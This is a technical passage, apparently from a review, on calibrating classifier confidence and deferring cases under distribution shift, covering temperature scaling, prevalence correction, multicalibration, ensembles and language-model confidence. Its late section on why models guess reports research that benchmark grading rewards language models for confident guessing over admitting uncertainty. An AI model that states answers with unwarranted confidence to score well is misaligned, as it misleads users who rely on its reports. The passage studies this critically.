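A team can test whether the confidence ranking has room to improve by training a second model to predict the first model's errors from the input and the first model's internal features. If the second model predicts those errors better than the first model's confidence does, the confidence scores are missing information available in the input or the features. Rabanser and Papernot found that the averaged networks were among the few that reliably predicted their own errors.

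Their analysis treats all errors as equally bad. A team that considers a missed tumour far worse than a false alarm would have to plot average cost, rather than accuracy, against coverage, and the formula for the ideal would no longer apply.

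## Calibrating the model and correcting for anticipated shifts

Chow's rule needs confidence scores that are accurate near the threshold, but trained networks rarely produce them. A team therefore starts by recalibrating the model on data like its training data, then lists the ways the data are likely to change and chooses a correction for each.

### Recalibrating on held-out data

Recalibration needs labelled cases that were not used in training, because a network's scores would seem to need no correction on data it has memorised.

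The most common method is temperature scaling, which Tomani, Gruber and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, trace to work by Guo and colleagues in 2017. If z_j is the raw output, or logit, that a network gives answer j, the confidence at temperature T is

$$\text{confidence} = \max_j \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_i e^{z_i/T}}$$

For a yes-or-no question with a single logit z, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)), where T is the temperature. A logit of 4 gives 0.98 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 2. The team chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out cases. The predicted answer stays the same because dividing by a positive T doesn't change the sign of z.

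A single number can correct only a general tendency towards overconfidence or underconfidence. Isotonic regression can lower some scores a lot and others hardly at all, because it fits a rising step function from the model's scores to the share of correct predictions. With few held-out cases, though, it can fit noise in the sample.

Neither method accounts for a future shift. If we treat the opening worked example as a yes-or-no question, the best temperature before the shift is about 1.13, which lowers the top group's confidence from 0.95 to 0.93, matching its accuracy. After the shift, the best temperature is about 2.25. A team that kept using 1.13 would still report 0.93 confidence for predictions that are right 80 percent of the time.

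### Listing the changes to expect

A team can use the description of the operating domain to identify expected shifts. If the system will run in winter, in five more hospitals or on a cheaper scanner, the data will change in ways the team can prepare for. For each expected shift, the team needs either data that represent it or an assumption about what stays the same.

| Expected change | What can represent it before deployment | Correction |
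|---|---|---|
| A disease becomes more common, for example in flu season | An estimate of the new prevalence, and the assumption that the disease looks the same | Odds correction |
| A different mix of patients | Unlabelled records from the new setting, and the assumption that similar patients have the same risk | Importance weighting |
| A new hospital or scanner | Labelled data from several hospitals or scanners | Calibration across domains |
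| Fog, blur or sensor noise | Labelled images degraded by software | Perturbed calibration set |
| Some patient groups become more common, but nobody knows which | Labelled data that record the relevant features | Multicalibration |
| New diagnostic criteria | Cases labelled under the new criteria | Retraining or recalibration on the new labels |

The direction of cause and effect helps developers choose between the assumptions for the first two rows. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tell developers to check that the label causes the image before they correct for prevalence. Pneumonia changes a chest X-ray, so when more patients have pneumonia, pneumonia cases should still look much the same, which makes this label shift. A program that predicts death from age and smoking predicts an effect from its causes. If the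 population ages, the risk of a 70-year-old smoker should stay about the same, which makes this covariate shift.

In practice, several shifts often occur together. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested models on eight tasks with naturally occurring shifts. In their chest X-ray and retina tasks, the scanner, the patient population and the prevalence all changed at once. A team facing such a combination may need several corrections, and none of the assumptions behind them will hold exactly.

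### Correcting for a change in prevalence

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient is sick, given an image x, are the product of two ratios:

$$\frac{P(\text{sick}\mid x)}{P(\text{healthy}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid \text{sick})}{p(x\mid \text{healthy})}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Here π is the prevalence. Under label shift, sick patients' images and healthy patients' images each look as they did before, so the ratio in the middle stays fixed. Only the prevalence changes, from π to π′:

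$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If prevalence rises from 5 to 15 percent, the multiplier is 0.1765/0.0526 = 3.35. A prediction of 0.20 has odds of 0.25, which become 0.84, so the corrected probability is 0.46. With more than two possible answers, the team multiplies each probability by that answer's new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to sum to one.

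The correction can change the decision even when the predicted probability is very low. In the earlier example, where missing a disease was as bad as 100 deferrals, the model could answer "healthy" only if the risk was 1 percent or less. After the rise in prevalence, a patient with an uncorrected prediction of 0.5 percent has a risk of 1.7 percent and should see a doctor.

Temperature scaling cannot make this correction because it divides the logits, whereas multiplying the odds by 3.35 adds 1.21 to every logit. A logit of zero gives a probability of 0.50 at any temperature, but the correct probability after the rise is 0.77. Godau and colleagues therefore add a constant for each class to the scaled logits. They fit the constants and the temperature together on the old labelled data, weighting each case by the new share of its class divided by the old share.

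They tested this on 30 medical image tasks, starting from balanced classes and making one class up to ten times as common as another. Calibration error grew with the imbalance under ordinary temperature scaling but stayed close to zero with the weighted method, even when the assumed prevalences were slightly off. Compared with no recalibration, the average loss from the models' decisions fell by 25 percent. Few developers recalibrate their models. Only one of 53 papers that used the same datasets mentioned it. The experiment favours the method, however, because the researchers created each shift by resampling images from a single dataset, which kept the images within each class the same. In a hospital, those images may change too.

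#### Estimating the new prevalence without labels

A hospital may know the new prevalence from medical records or epidemiological studies. If it doesn't, it can estimate the prevalence from the model's output on unlabelled cases. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) describes two families of methods for this.

One uses the model's known error rates. Take a model that flags 80 percent of sick patients and 10 percent of healthy ones. At a prevalence of π, it flags a share of 0.80π + 0.10(1 − π) of all patients. If it now flags 20.5 percent, then

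$$\pi = \frac{0.205-0.10}{0.80-0.10} = 0.15$$

This works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because it uses only the number of flags. It becomes unstable when the model flags sick and healthy patients at similar rates, since the denominator is then close to zero.

The other family estimates the new prevalence iteratively. It starts from the old prevalence, corrects each patient's probability for the current estimate, and takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the next estimate. It repeats this from the original probabilities until the estimate stops changing. This requires calibrated probabilities, so the team must recalibrate first. Popordanoska and colleagues compared four estimators on artificially unbalanced sets of photographs and got the best results from a version of the error-rate method that damps unstable estimates.

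An error in the estimated prevalence carries over into the corrected probabilities. The prediction of 0.20 becomes 0.35 if the new prevalence is 10 percent and 0.54 if it is 20 percent, so a team should check whether its decisions would change across the range of plausible prevalences.

### Correcting for a different mix of inputs

Under covariate shift, old cases remain informative about new ones, but in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects the proportions by giving each old case a weight:

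$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

In the earlier example of easy and hard inputs, accuracy fell from 80 to 75 percent when the share of hard inputs grew from half to three quarters. A team can predict that fall without new labels by reweighting the old data. Hard inputs (70 percent correct) get a weight of 0.75/0.50 = 1.5 and easy inputs (90 percent correct) get a weight of 0.25/0.50 = 0.5, so the weighted accuracy is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.70 = 0.75.

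Real inputs don't come marked as easy or hard, so developers train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and convert its probabilities into weights. They then fit the temperature on the weighted old cases. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) describe two methods of this kind in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* and point out that a team has to recompute the weights and the temperature for every new shift.

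The method fails where the old data do not cover the new inputs. If patients over 90 made up 2 of 1,000 old cases and make up a fifth of new ones, each of the two gets a weight of 100. The usual formula for effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares. By this measure, the 1,000 weighted cases are equivalent to only about 48 unweighted ones. If the old data contain nobody over 90, weighting cannot help because there are no such cases to weight. The result then describes only the patients the old data cover, and the team cannot tell this from the output.

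In *Universal adaptability* (2022), Kim, Kern and colleagues tested weighting on survey data, making the shifts steadily more extreme. The estimates were close to correct on average but varied widely from sample to sample. Capping the largest weights reduced the variation but increased the error.

### Using several known sites

A model can be well calibrated on pooled data from 20 hospitals but badly calibrated at each of them, because overconfidence at some cancels underconfidence at others. Pooled calibration is therefore a poor guide to how well calibrated the model will be at a new hospital.

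Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, use the differences between sites instead of averaging them away:

1. Fit a separate temperature on the labelled data from each site.
2. Take the network's internal features for every case, and fit a linear regression that predicts the site's temperature from them.
3. For a new case, predict a temperature from its features and use it to compute the confidence.

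An image that resembles those from a site with a temperature of 2 gets a temperature near 2, even if its site is unknown.

Predicting temperatures helped more on some datasets than on others. For microscope images of cells, with four experimental batches for calibration and 14 unseen ones for testing, it reduced the average calibration error from 13.8 percent with a single temperature to 5.3 percent. For photographs of landmarks, the error fell only from 10.8 to 9.8 percent. The method did slightly worse than a single temperature on a minority of sites.

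It should work when the new site resembles a mixture of the known ones. Yu and colleagues support this with an error bound for a new site that grows with the distance between the site's inputs and the closest mixture. Roschewitz and colleagues call the need for several representative sites "a highly impractical assumption". That is fair for a developer with one hospital's data, but a company that already serves 20 hospitals and plans to add another has the data, and pooling them would waste information.

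### Using known corruptions

Developers can simulate some shifts. Tomani and colleagues add random noise to the held-out images before fitting the calibrator. Each image gets one of ten noise levels, from almost none to enough to reduce the model's accuracy to chance. The calibrator therefore learns from cases where the model is often wrong.

The researchers tested 11 networks on corruptions that differed from the added noise, such as rotation, blur and fog. With temperature scaling, the noisy calibration set lowered the average calibration error for nine of them, in one case from 0.158 to 0.053. It made almost no difference for one and roughly doubled the error for another, from 0.045 to 0.093, so calibrating on noisy data is not a safe default.

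A single temperature fitted to clean and noisy images together is too high for the clean ones and too low for the noisiest. It left calibration on clean images about as poor as with no recalibration. Isotonic regression largely avoided this problem, which Tomani and colleagues attribute to its greater flexibility. A team that knows its cameras will be used in fog should also add simulated fog to the calibration images rather than rely on generic noise, because the calibrator learns only from the corruptions in its calibration data.

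Salvador and colleagues avoid the compromise by fitting a separate temperature for each noise level. For each new batch of images, they choose the level at which the model's mean confidence on the calibration images is closest to its mean confidence on the batch. This needs no new labels, but it fails if accuracy drops while confidence does not. That happened in the worked example, so the method would have matched the shifted data to the clean calibration set and corrected nothing.

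The 2025 comparison by Roschewitz and colleagues is a reason to try simple methods first. They trained 420 models, tested ten ways of recalibrating them, and found that recent methods designed for shift did not necessarily do much better than simpler ones. For single models, adding a few photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the calibration set helped most, whichever calibrator they used. Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data. If 95 percent of cases are familiar, a method that lowers calibration error by five points on shifted cases but raises it by one point on familiar ones raises the average error. The method may still be worth using if the shifted cases are the dangerous ones.

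### Calibrating within many groups at once

The corrections so far require a team to know which shift is coming. Multicalibration asks for less. A model is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within each of many overlapping groups, such as women, smokers, people over 65, and women over 65 who smoke. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, write the condition as

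$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-f(X))\,h(X)\mid f(X)=v\bigr]=0$$

for every predicted probability v and every function h in a chosen class. Y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, and f(X) is the predicted probability. If h is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else, the condition means that the predictions are calibrated among smokers.

This helps under covariate shift because changing the mix of patients amounts to reweighting the old ones. If the class contains the weight function w(x) from importance weighting, the condition already holds with h = w, and the model stays calibrated after the shift. In the example of easy and hard inputs, a model that had reported 0.90 for the easy ones and 0.70 for the hard ones would have stayed calibrated in any mixture of the two, even one that nobody had foreseen.

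Developers can add multicalibration to a finished model with a procedure known as MCBoost:

1. On labelled held-out data, search the class for the function most strongly correlated with the model's errors.
2. Adjust the predictions a little to reduce that correlation.
3. Repeat until no function in the class has a correlation above a set tolerance.

#### What the theorem guarantees

Kim and colleagues proved that one such model, built only from old data, can compete with importance weighting computed separately for each new population when estimating an average outcome, such as a death rate. For any covariate shift, the model's error in that estimate is at most the error of weighting with the best function in the class, plus the tolerance, plus a term for how badly that function fits the true shift. The guarantee therefore covers every covariate shift that the class can describe, including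 those that nobody named. The theorem needs only a weaker form of the condition above, which does not have to hold at each predicted probability. A team that defers cases by confidence needs the stronger form.

Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, show when a model remains multicalibrated after a shift. Before the shift, it must be calibrated under every product of a possible shift's weighting and a group of interest. For example, to stay calibrated among smokers after the population ages, it must have been calibrated on smokers weighted towards old age.

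Kim and colleagues tested their approach by using one US health survey to predict 15-year death rates in another. The actual rate was 27.7 percent in the first survey and 17.6 percent in the second. An ordinary model overestimated the second rate by 1.1 percentage points, the multicalibrated version by 0.5, and importance weighting by 2.4. Multicalibration also reduced the error in 11 of 12 demographic groups. For people aged 18 to 24, it cut the overestimate from 6.0 to 1.8 points, which is still large compared with the actual death rate of 2.2 percent.

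#### What the class leaves out

The result depends on the choice of class. Ye and Li found in simulations that searching with decision trees corrected complicated shifts much better than searching with linear functions, and they suggest trees as a safer default when a team knows little about the coming shift. Kim and colleagues had found that trees worked well when a decision tree generated the shift but produced considerable errors when a logistic formula generated it. Neither choice is safe in general, so a team that expects particular shifts should include those shifts in the class explicitly.

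Shifts that depend on variables nobody recorded are also outside the class. In the simulations, no search method could correct errors in demographic groups when the data did not include group membership. No class can cover types of patients absent from the old data.

Rare groups get weak protection even when the class includes them. Ye and Li's bound divides the tolerance by the group's share of the old data. If the tolerance is 0.01 and a group makes up 5 percent of old patients, the average error in a new population consisting only of that group could be as high as 0.20. Halving the tolerance takes about four times as much data. Including many small groups can also make the predictions slightly less accurate overall.

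The largest omission is a change in the relation between input and answer, such as new diagnostic criteria. Functions of the input alone cannot represent it. Wu and colleagues let the functions depend on the answer as well and prove that recalibration cannot much improve the resulting models in any target population that the class of functions represents. The developers then have to know roughly how the relation might change, for example from data collected in several regions. They cannot include every function, because too rich a class would require the model to predict every outcome perfectly.

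### Signs of the wrong correction

A correction based on the wrong assumption can be worse than no correction. Suppose a clinic's disease rate rises from 5 to 15 percent because its patients are older, while the risk at each age stays the same. A calibrated model that uses age remains calibrated, but the label-shift correction would raise its prediction from 0.20 to 0.46 for a patient whose risk is still 20 percent. The clinic can detect the mistake by averaging the uncorrected predictions. If the average is already 15 percent, the predictions reflect the change and need no correction. Under true label shift, the average would be below 15 percent.

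Estimating prevalence from the model's flags can go wrong in a similar way. The model in the earlier example flagged 80 percent of sick patients and 10 percent of healthy ones, so a flag rate of 20.5 percent implied a prevalence of 15 percent. A new scanner that raised the false alarm rate to about 17 percent would produce the same flag rate with prevalence still at 5 percent. The hospital would then believe that 59 percent of flagged patients were sick, when only 20 percent were.

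A second threshold can expose this error without labels. Suppose a stricter threshold used to flag 50 percent of sick patients and 2 percent of healthy ones, and the new scanner doubles the rate for healthy patients to 4 percent. The model now flags 6.3 percent of all patients at that threshold, which implies a prevalence of 9 percent. Under label shift, both thresholds should give the same prevalence apart from sampling error, so estimates of 15 and 9 percent from a large sample mean that the images have changed. A negative estimate, or one that contradicts medical records, also suggests this.

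Importance weighting is suspect when a few cases receive most of the total weight, or when the second classifier can tell old inputs from new ones almost perfectly. Both mean that the old and new inputs barely overlap.

The pattern of errors on labelled cases from the new setting helps to identify the cause. Probabilities that are too high at every level suggest that the assumed prevalence is too high. If high probabilities are too high and low ones too low, the temperature is too low. Errors confined to one site or age group suggest that the correction worked on average but not for that group. Godau and colleagues consider validation in the new environment indispensable. Fifty labelled cases among the flagged patients would be enough to reveal the scanner problem, where the gap is 39 points, but detecting an error of one or two points would take far more.

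## Choosing an estimation method for unanticipated shifts

The corrections described so far need either data that represent the shift or an assumption about what stays the same. For an unanticipated shift a team has neither, so it must choose a method before it knows what the data will look like. The best available guidance comes from experiments in which researchers tune each method on unshifted data and then measure its calibration on shifts they did not use for tuning. The important result is how quickly calibration worsens as the shift grows, because the best method on unshifted data is often not the best under shift.

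### Why networks can be confident about unfamiliar inputs

Training adjusts a network's scores only where there are training data. Elsewhere, the scores depend on how the learned function extrapolates, which is often to high confidence.

Suppose a classifier tells cars from trucks by length alone. The cars in its training data are about 4 metres long and the trucks about 8 metres, and the classifier has learned a logit for "truck" of 2 × (length − 6). An 8-metre truck gets a logit of 4 and a confidence of 0.98. A 20-metre tram, which is unlike anything in the training data, gets a logit of 28 and a confidence that rounds to 1. Confidence increases with distance from the 6-metre boundary between the classes, and the tram is farther from it than the cars and trucks are. Temperature scaling with T = 2 halves the tram's logit to 14, which still gives a confidence above 0.99999.

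Large networks can behave in the same way. Many are built from piecewise linear units, so along a straight line away from the training data the network eventually becomes linear, and the gap between the highest logit and the others usually keeps growing.

A network can also be confident about an unfamiliar image because it reduces the image to the features that helped it separate the training classes. It may discard whatever would show that the image is unfamiliar. A printed B has two closed loops, so a digit classifier may treat it as an 8. When Ovadia and colleagues gave digit classifiers a dataset that contained no digits, most of the methods they compared still produced confident predictions.

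Long training can make overconfidence worse. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, followed image classifiers and a fine-tuned language model through training. Calibration error reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. For one network on CIFAR-10, the minimum came after about 60 of 200 passes through the data. Images classified with low confidence at that stage were eventually classified with almost as much confidence as the easy ones. These measurements used familiar data, so they don't show that stopping early protects against a shift. A team can still save early versions of a network with little effort and compare them.

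### Averaging several networks

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks that do the same task. The procedure is simple:

1. Train M networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights.
2. Give each new input to all of them.
3. For every possible answer y, average the probabilities that the networks assign to it.
4. Predict the answer with the highest average, and use that average as the confidence.

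$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(y\mid x)$$

The networks mostly agree near the training data because they have all fitted the same labels. Farther away, nothing forces them to agree, and their different starting weights can lead to different predictions.

Suppose five networks estimate the probability that an object is a pedestrian as 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30. The average is about 0.75. With a threshold of 0.95, a system using either of the first two networks alone would act on the prediction, but one using the ensemble average would defer.

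Averaging never produces a confidence higher than the members' average confidence. The fifth network favours "not a pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.70, so the members' confidences average 0.83 while the ensemble's is 0.75. The lower confidence helps when the members are overconfident, as networks usually are under shift. But if the members are calibrated, an ensemble at least as accurate as they are tends to be underconfident. This may be why the earlier studies that Roschewitz and colleagues reviewed disagree about whether ensembles are better calibrated than their members.

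Ensemble members make the same error when they share its cause. Five length-based classifiers trained on the same cars and trucks would all put the boundary near 6 metres and call the tram a truck with a confidence near 1. If every training image of a disease came from one scanner, every member could learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disease. If the diagnostic criteria changed after training, every member would still give the diagnosis that used to be correct. When every member gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.97, the ensemble does too. Networks that differ in design or pretraining should share fewer of these causes, but gaps in the training data affect them all.

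### Bayesian methods and outlier data

Approximate Bayesian methods also average over many predictions, but they get them from a single network. Instead of one value for each weight, a Bayesian network has a probability distribution over all its weights θ, given the training data D, and its prediction is the average over that distribution:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

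Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. Monte Carlo dropout approximates it by running the network several times, with different randomly chosen units switched off each time, and averaging the outputs. Variational inference learns a mean and a spread for each weight, then samples weights from the resulting distributions. Some versions reduce computation by doing this only for the last layer.

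An ensemble of five networks takes five times the storage and computation of a single network. Dropout needs no extra storage and variational inference roughly doubles the storage, but both need several runs for each prediction.

Developers can also lower a network's confidence using outlier data unrelated to the task. They can penalise confident predictions on the outliers during training, or include the outliers in recalibration. Roschewitz and colleagues added texture photographs to their calibration sets, with a target of equal probability for every class.

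Suppose a yes-or-no classifier gives every image a confidence of 0.95 and is right on 95 percent of 1,000 calibration images. Adding 100 textures with a target of 0.50 lowers the best-fitting confidence to (1,000 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.50) / 1,100 = 0.91. The classifier is now four points underconfident on familiar images, but if a shift lowers its accuracy to 85 percent, it will be six points overconfident instead of ten. The textures don't need to resemble the shift, because they lower confidence generally. Lower confidence also leads to more deferrals. With a deferral threshold of 0.95, this classifier would now defer every familiar case.

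### Results on simulated corruptions

Ovadia and colleagues' 2019 study is the usual starting point for comparing these methods. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on images altered with 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each, without tuning any method on the corrupted images. The table gives the ECE across the 80 corrupted versions of each dataset. A quarter of the versions had an error at or above the upper quartile.

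| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on unshifted images and mild corruptions. On CIFAR-10, the lower quartile of its calibration error was 0.022, compared with 0.031 for the ensemble. As the corruption grew stronger, temperature scaling's error rose sharply, while the ensemble's rose least. Most of the ensemble's advantage came from the first five members. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not reproduce this advantage, so the extra capacity was not the reason for it.

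Ensembles were not the best method on every dataset. When the researchers scrambled some of the categories in advertising data, the ensemble's median error was 0.100, about the same as an ordinary network's 0.097. Dropout did better, at 0.085, and temperature scaling made calibration worse, at 0.113. Variational inference gave the best results on handwritten digits, but the researchers struggled to make it work on larger datasets. Applying Bayesian methods to only the last layer brought little or no improvement on CIFAR-10, possibly because the earlier layers have already turned an unfamiliar image into familiar features.

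In a test with genetic data, networks trained to identify 10 classes of bacteria received DNA sequences from these classes mixed with sequences from 60 others, which they had no way to label correctly. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65 percent of the predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

These networks were fairly small and not pretrained, and software produced the image corruptions. The ensemble was also far from safe in absolute terms, since on a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 versions its confidence was off by an average of at least 11 percentage points.

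### Results on real shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues provide more recent and more realistic evidence. Their 420 models covered eight tasks, four of them medical. They trained mammogram models on images from one scanner and tested them on images from five others. For tissue slides, they trained on data from three hospitals and tested on data from two others, where the staining was different. For retina photographs, they trained on one collection and tested on two others, taken in different countries with different equipment. The non-medical tests included images from wildlife cameras at new locations. The researchers kept the settings of their training techniques the same for all tasks, because a team can't adjust those settings to a shift it doesn't know about.

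#### Pretraining and ensembles

Models fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, regardless of the recalibration method. The fine-tuned models still benefited from recalibration. Size did not explain the difference, since larger models trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated. The satellite-image study showed that pretraining on images closer to the task is not necessarily better.

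Roschewitz and colleagues found that averaging three models improved calibration on both shifted and unshifted data. They drew the three at random from a pool of models with different designs or pretraining, so the models in each ensemble probably shared fewer errors than those in Ovadia and colleagues' ensembles, which differed only in their random starting weights. Ensembles of fine-tuned models had the best calibration overall.

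Fitting a temperature to each ensemble member before averaging gave lower error on shifted data than fitting one temperature to the averaged output, which gave lower error on unshifted data in five of the eight tasks. This is consistent with the effect of averaging calibrated members, which tends to make the ensemble underconfident. That underconfidence leaves a margin for lower accuracy after a shift, and recalibrating the average removes that margin.

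#### Outlier data and the cost on familiar data

Textures also helped single models on the medical tasks, where the images look nothing like textures. Among fine-tuned models, temperature scaling with textures gave the best average over shifted and unshifted data in six of eight tasks. Textures made up about a tenth of the calibration set. The researchers chose that share after trying several on the same tasks, which a team facing an unknown shift couldn't do.

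In ensembles, the textures often worsened calibration under shift, as in the retina, mammogram and tissue-slide tasks, and worsened it even more on unshifted data. Averaging and textures both lower confidence, so combining them probably lowers it too far.

Among models trained from scratch, the trade-off between calibration on shifted data and calibration on unshifted data appeared in five of the eight tasks. It was clearest for methods that used textures.

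Another approach raises the temperature for inputs whose internal features are far from those of known cases. This addresses the tram problem directly. It helped considerably on mammograms, but it made some calibrators worse on tissue slides and had little effect on several other tasks.

Developers can also train models to be less confident. Label smoothing replaces a target of 1 with a slightly lower value, and entropy regularisation rewards less concentrated scores. Without recalibration, models trained from scratch with both techniques had the lowest ECE in seven of the eight tasks. In two tasks, their ECE was about half that of models trained the standard way. After recalibration, the training method made no consistent difference, so these techniques are mainly useful to a team that cannot recalibrate.

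A team that can train and run several models should therefore fine-tune three to five, preferably from different foundation models, fit a temperature to each on ordinary held-out data, and average their predictions, without using outliers. A team limited to one model should fine-tune it, recalibrate it with a small share of outliers, and then check how many additional familiar cases fall below its threshold. This advice applies to shifts in which the correct answer remains on the model's list, as it did in all eight tasks. Neither approach protects against a new disease or new diagnostic criteria.

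### Language and vision-language models

Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and vision-language models also accept images. These models need a separate choice of method because their answers don't come from a fixed list and most teams use a model that another company trained, so they cannot train five models of their own.

#### Three confidence signals

Token probabilities are the model's own probabilities for each piece of text it produces. The probability of a whole answer y with T tokens is the product

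$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

Token probabilities measure how likely a particular wording is. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.3 each to "Paris", "It is Paris" and "The capital is Paris", each wording looks doubtful even though the model assigns a total of 0.9 to the same fact. Token probabilities are easier to interpret when the answer is a single letter, as in a multiple-choice test. Some providers don't reveal them.

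Stated confidence is a number the model outputs when prompted to rate its confidence. Anyone can obtain it, but it can be nearly useless. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models trained to follow instructions report close to maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not their answers are right. In *CaliDist* (2026), the average ECE of stated confidence was 19 percent for Phi-4-mini and 23 percent for Gemma-3, both small models.

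For the third signal, agreement, a team asks the model the same question several times with some randomness and counts how many answers have the same meaning. If seven of ten answers agree, the confidence is 0.7. This avoids the wording problem but requires ten answers instead of one. It also has the same weakness as an ensemble, but more severely, because all the samples come from the same weights.

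*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can be well calibrated on one of these signals and badly calibrated on another, so a team should check the one it will use. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation. A model's internal activations contain well-calibrated information about whether its answer is right, but the direction that carries this information is almost unrelated to the one that determines stated confidence (their cosine similarity was below 0.04, where 1 means identical).

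Cautious wording is not a good substitute for these signals. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), answers with a hedge were wrong 64 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for answers without one, but three quarters of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, little better than chance.

#### What post-training does

Developers pretrain language models to predict the next token in a large body of text, using log loss, which favours calibrated probabilities. They then post-train the models to be helpful, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers rather than accurate probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model is well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training. *Position*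 (2026) cites two other studies in which reinforcement learning made calibration worse. After post-training, a model's stated confidence is sometimes a better signal than its probabilities, as *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* notes from earlier work, but it is still too high when a team simply asks for it.

A calibrated pretrained model can still make false statements. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. A calibrated model with no information about a birthday spreads its probability over the whole year, but any date it produces reads like a fact, so the uncertainty is visible only in the token probabilities.

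#### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues also argue that developers encourage guessing by the way they grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that is right with probability p earns p points on average, so on average guessing never scores worse than abstaining. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure, and developers who choose models by these scores will favor the one that guesses. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

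Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to say so in the question. Answering then pays off only if

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>t$$

For t = 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points. Abstaining scores 1 point less than a correct answer, and a wrong answer scores 10 points less, so Chow's rule gives the same threshold, 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

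Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using four leading models and 4,326 short factual questions. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. The researchers also tested an agreement check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers are inconsistent. The table gives results without a stated penalty, and its shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

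| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with check | Wrong with check | Selective risk with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% | 37% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but when GPT-5 gave two consistent answers, it was still wrong a quarter of the time. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would also rank every model lower for using the check.

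The grading argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it doesn't show that their internal probabilities are wrong. A model can guess because guessing earned points and still assign its guess a low probability. The experiment also didn't test whether grading caused the behaviour, since the researchers didn't train any models under different rules. A team with access to a useful uncertainty signal can set its own threshold for abstaining instead of relying on the model to abstain.

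#### Results under shift in 2026

Language models also lose calibration on unfamiliar tasks. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) took the most common of several answers and averaged the confidence stated with it. ECE was 17.6 percent on tasks like those in training and 30.5 percent on others. Extra training for calibration lowered these figures to 9.7 and 18.2 percent, so the error on unfamiliar tasks was still nearly twice as high. *CALIBER* (2026) trained a model to give calibrated confidence on mathematics problems. This also improved calibration on general-knowledge and science questions, though a clear error remained.

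Confidence estimates based on agreement stay comparatively well calibrated under shift. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), an agreement-based method had an ECE of 0.08 when the test questions were in different languages from the calibration questions, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. A version that combined agreement with token probabilities did well on familiar data but worse under every type of shift, apparently because the relation between the two signals changed from one dataset to another.

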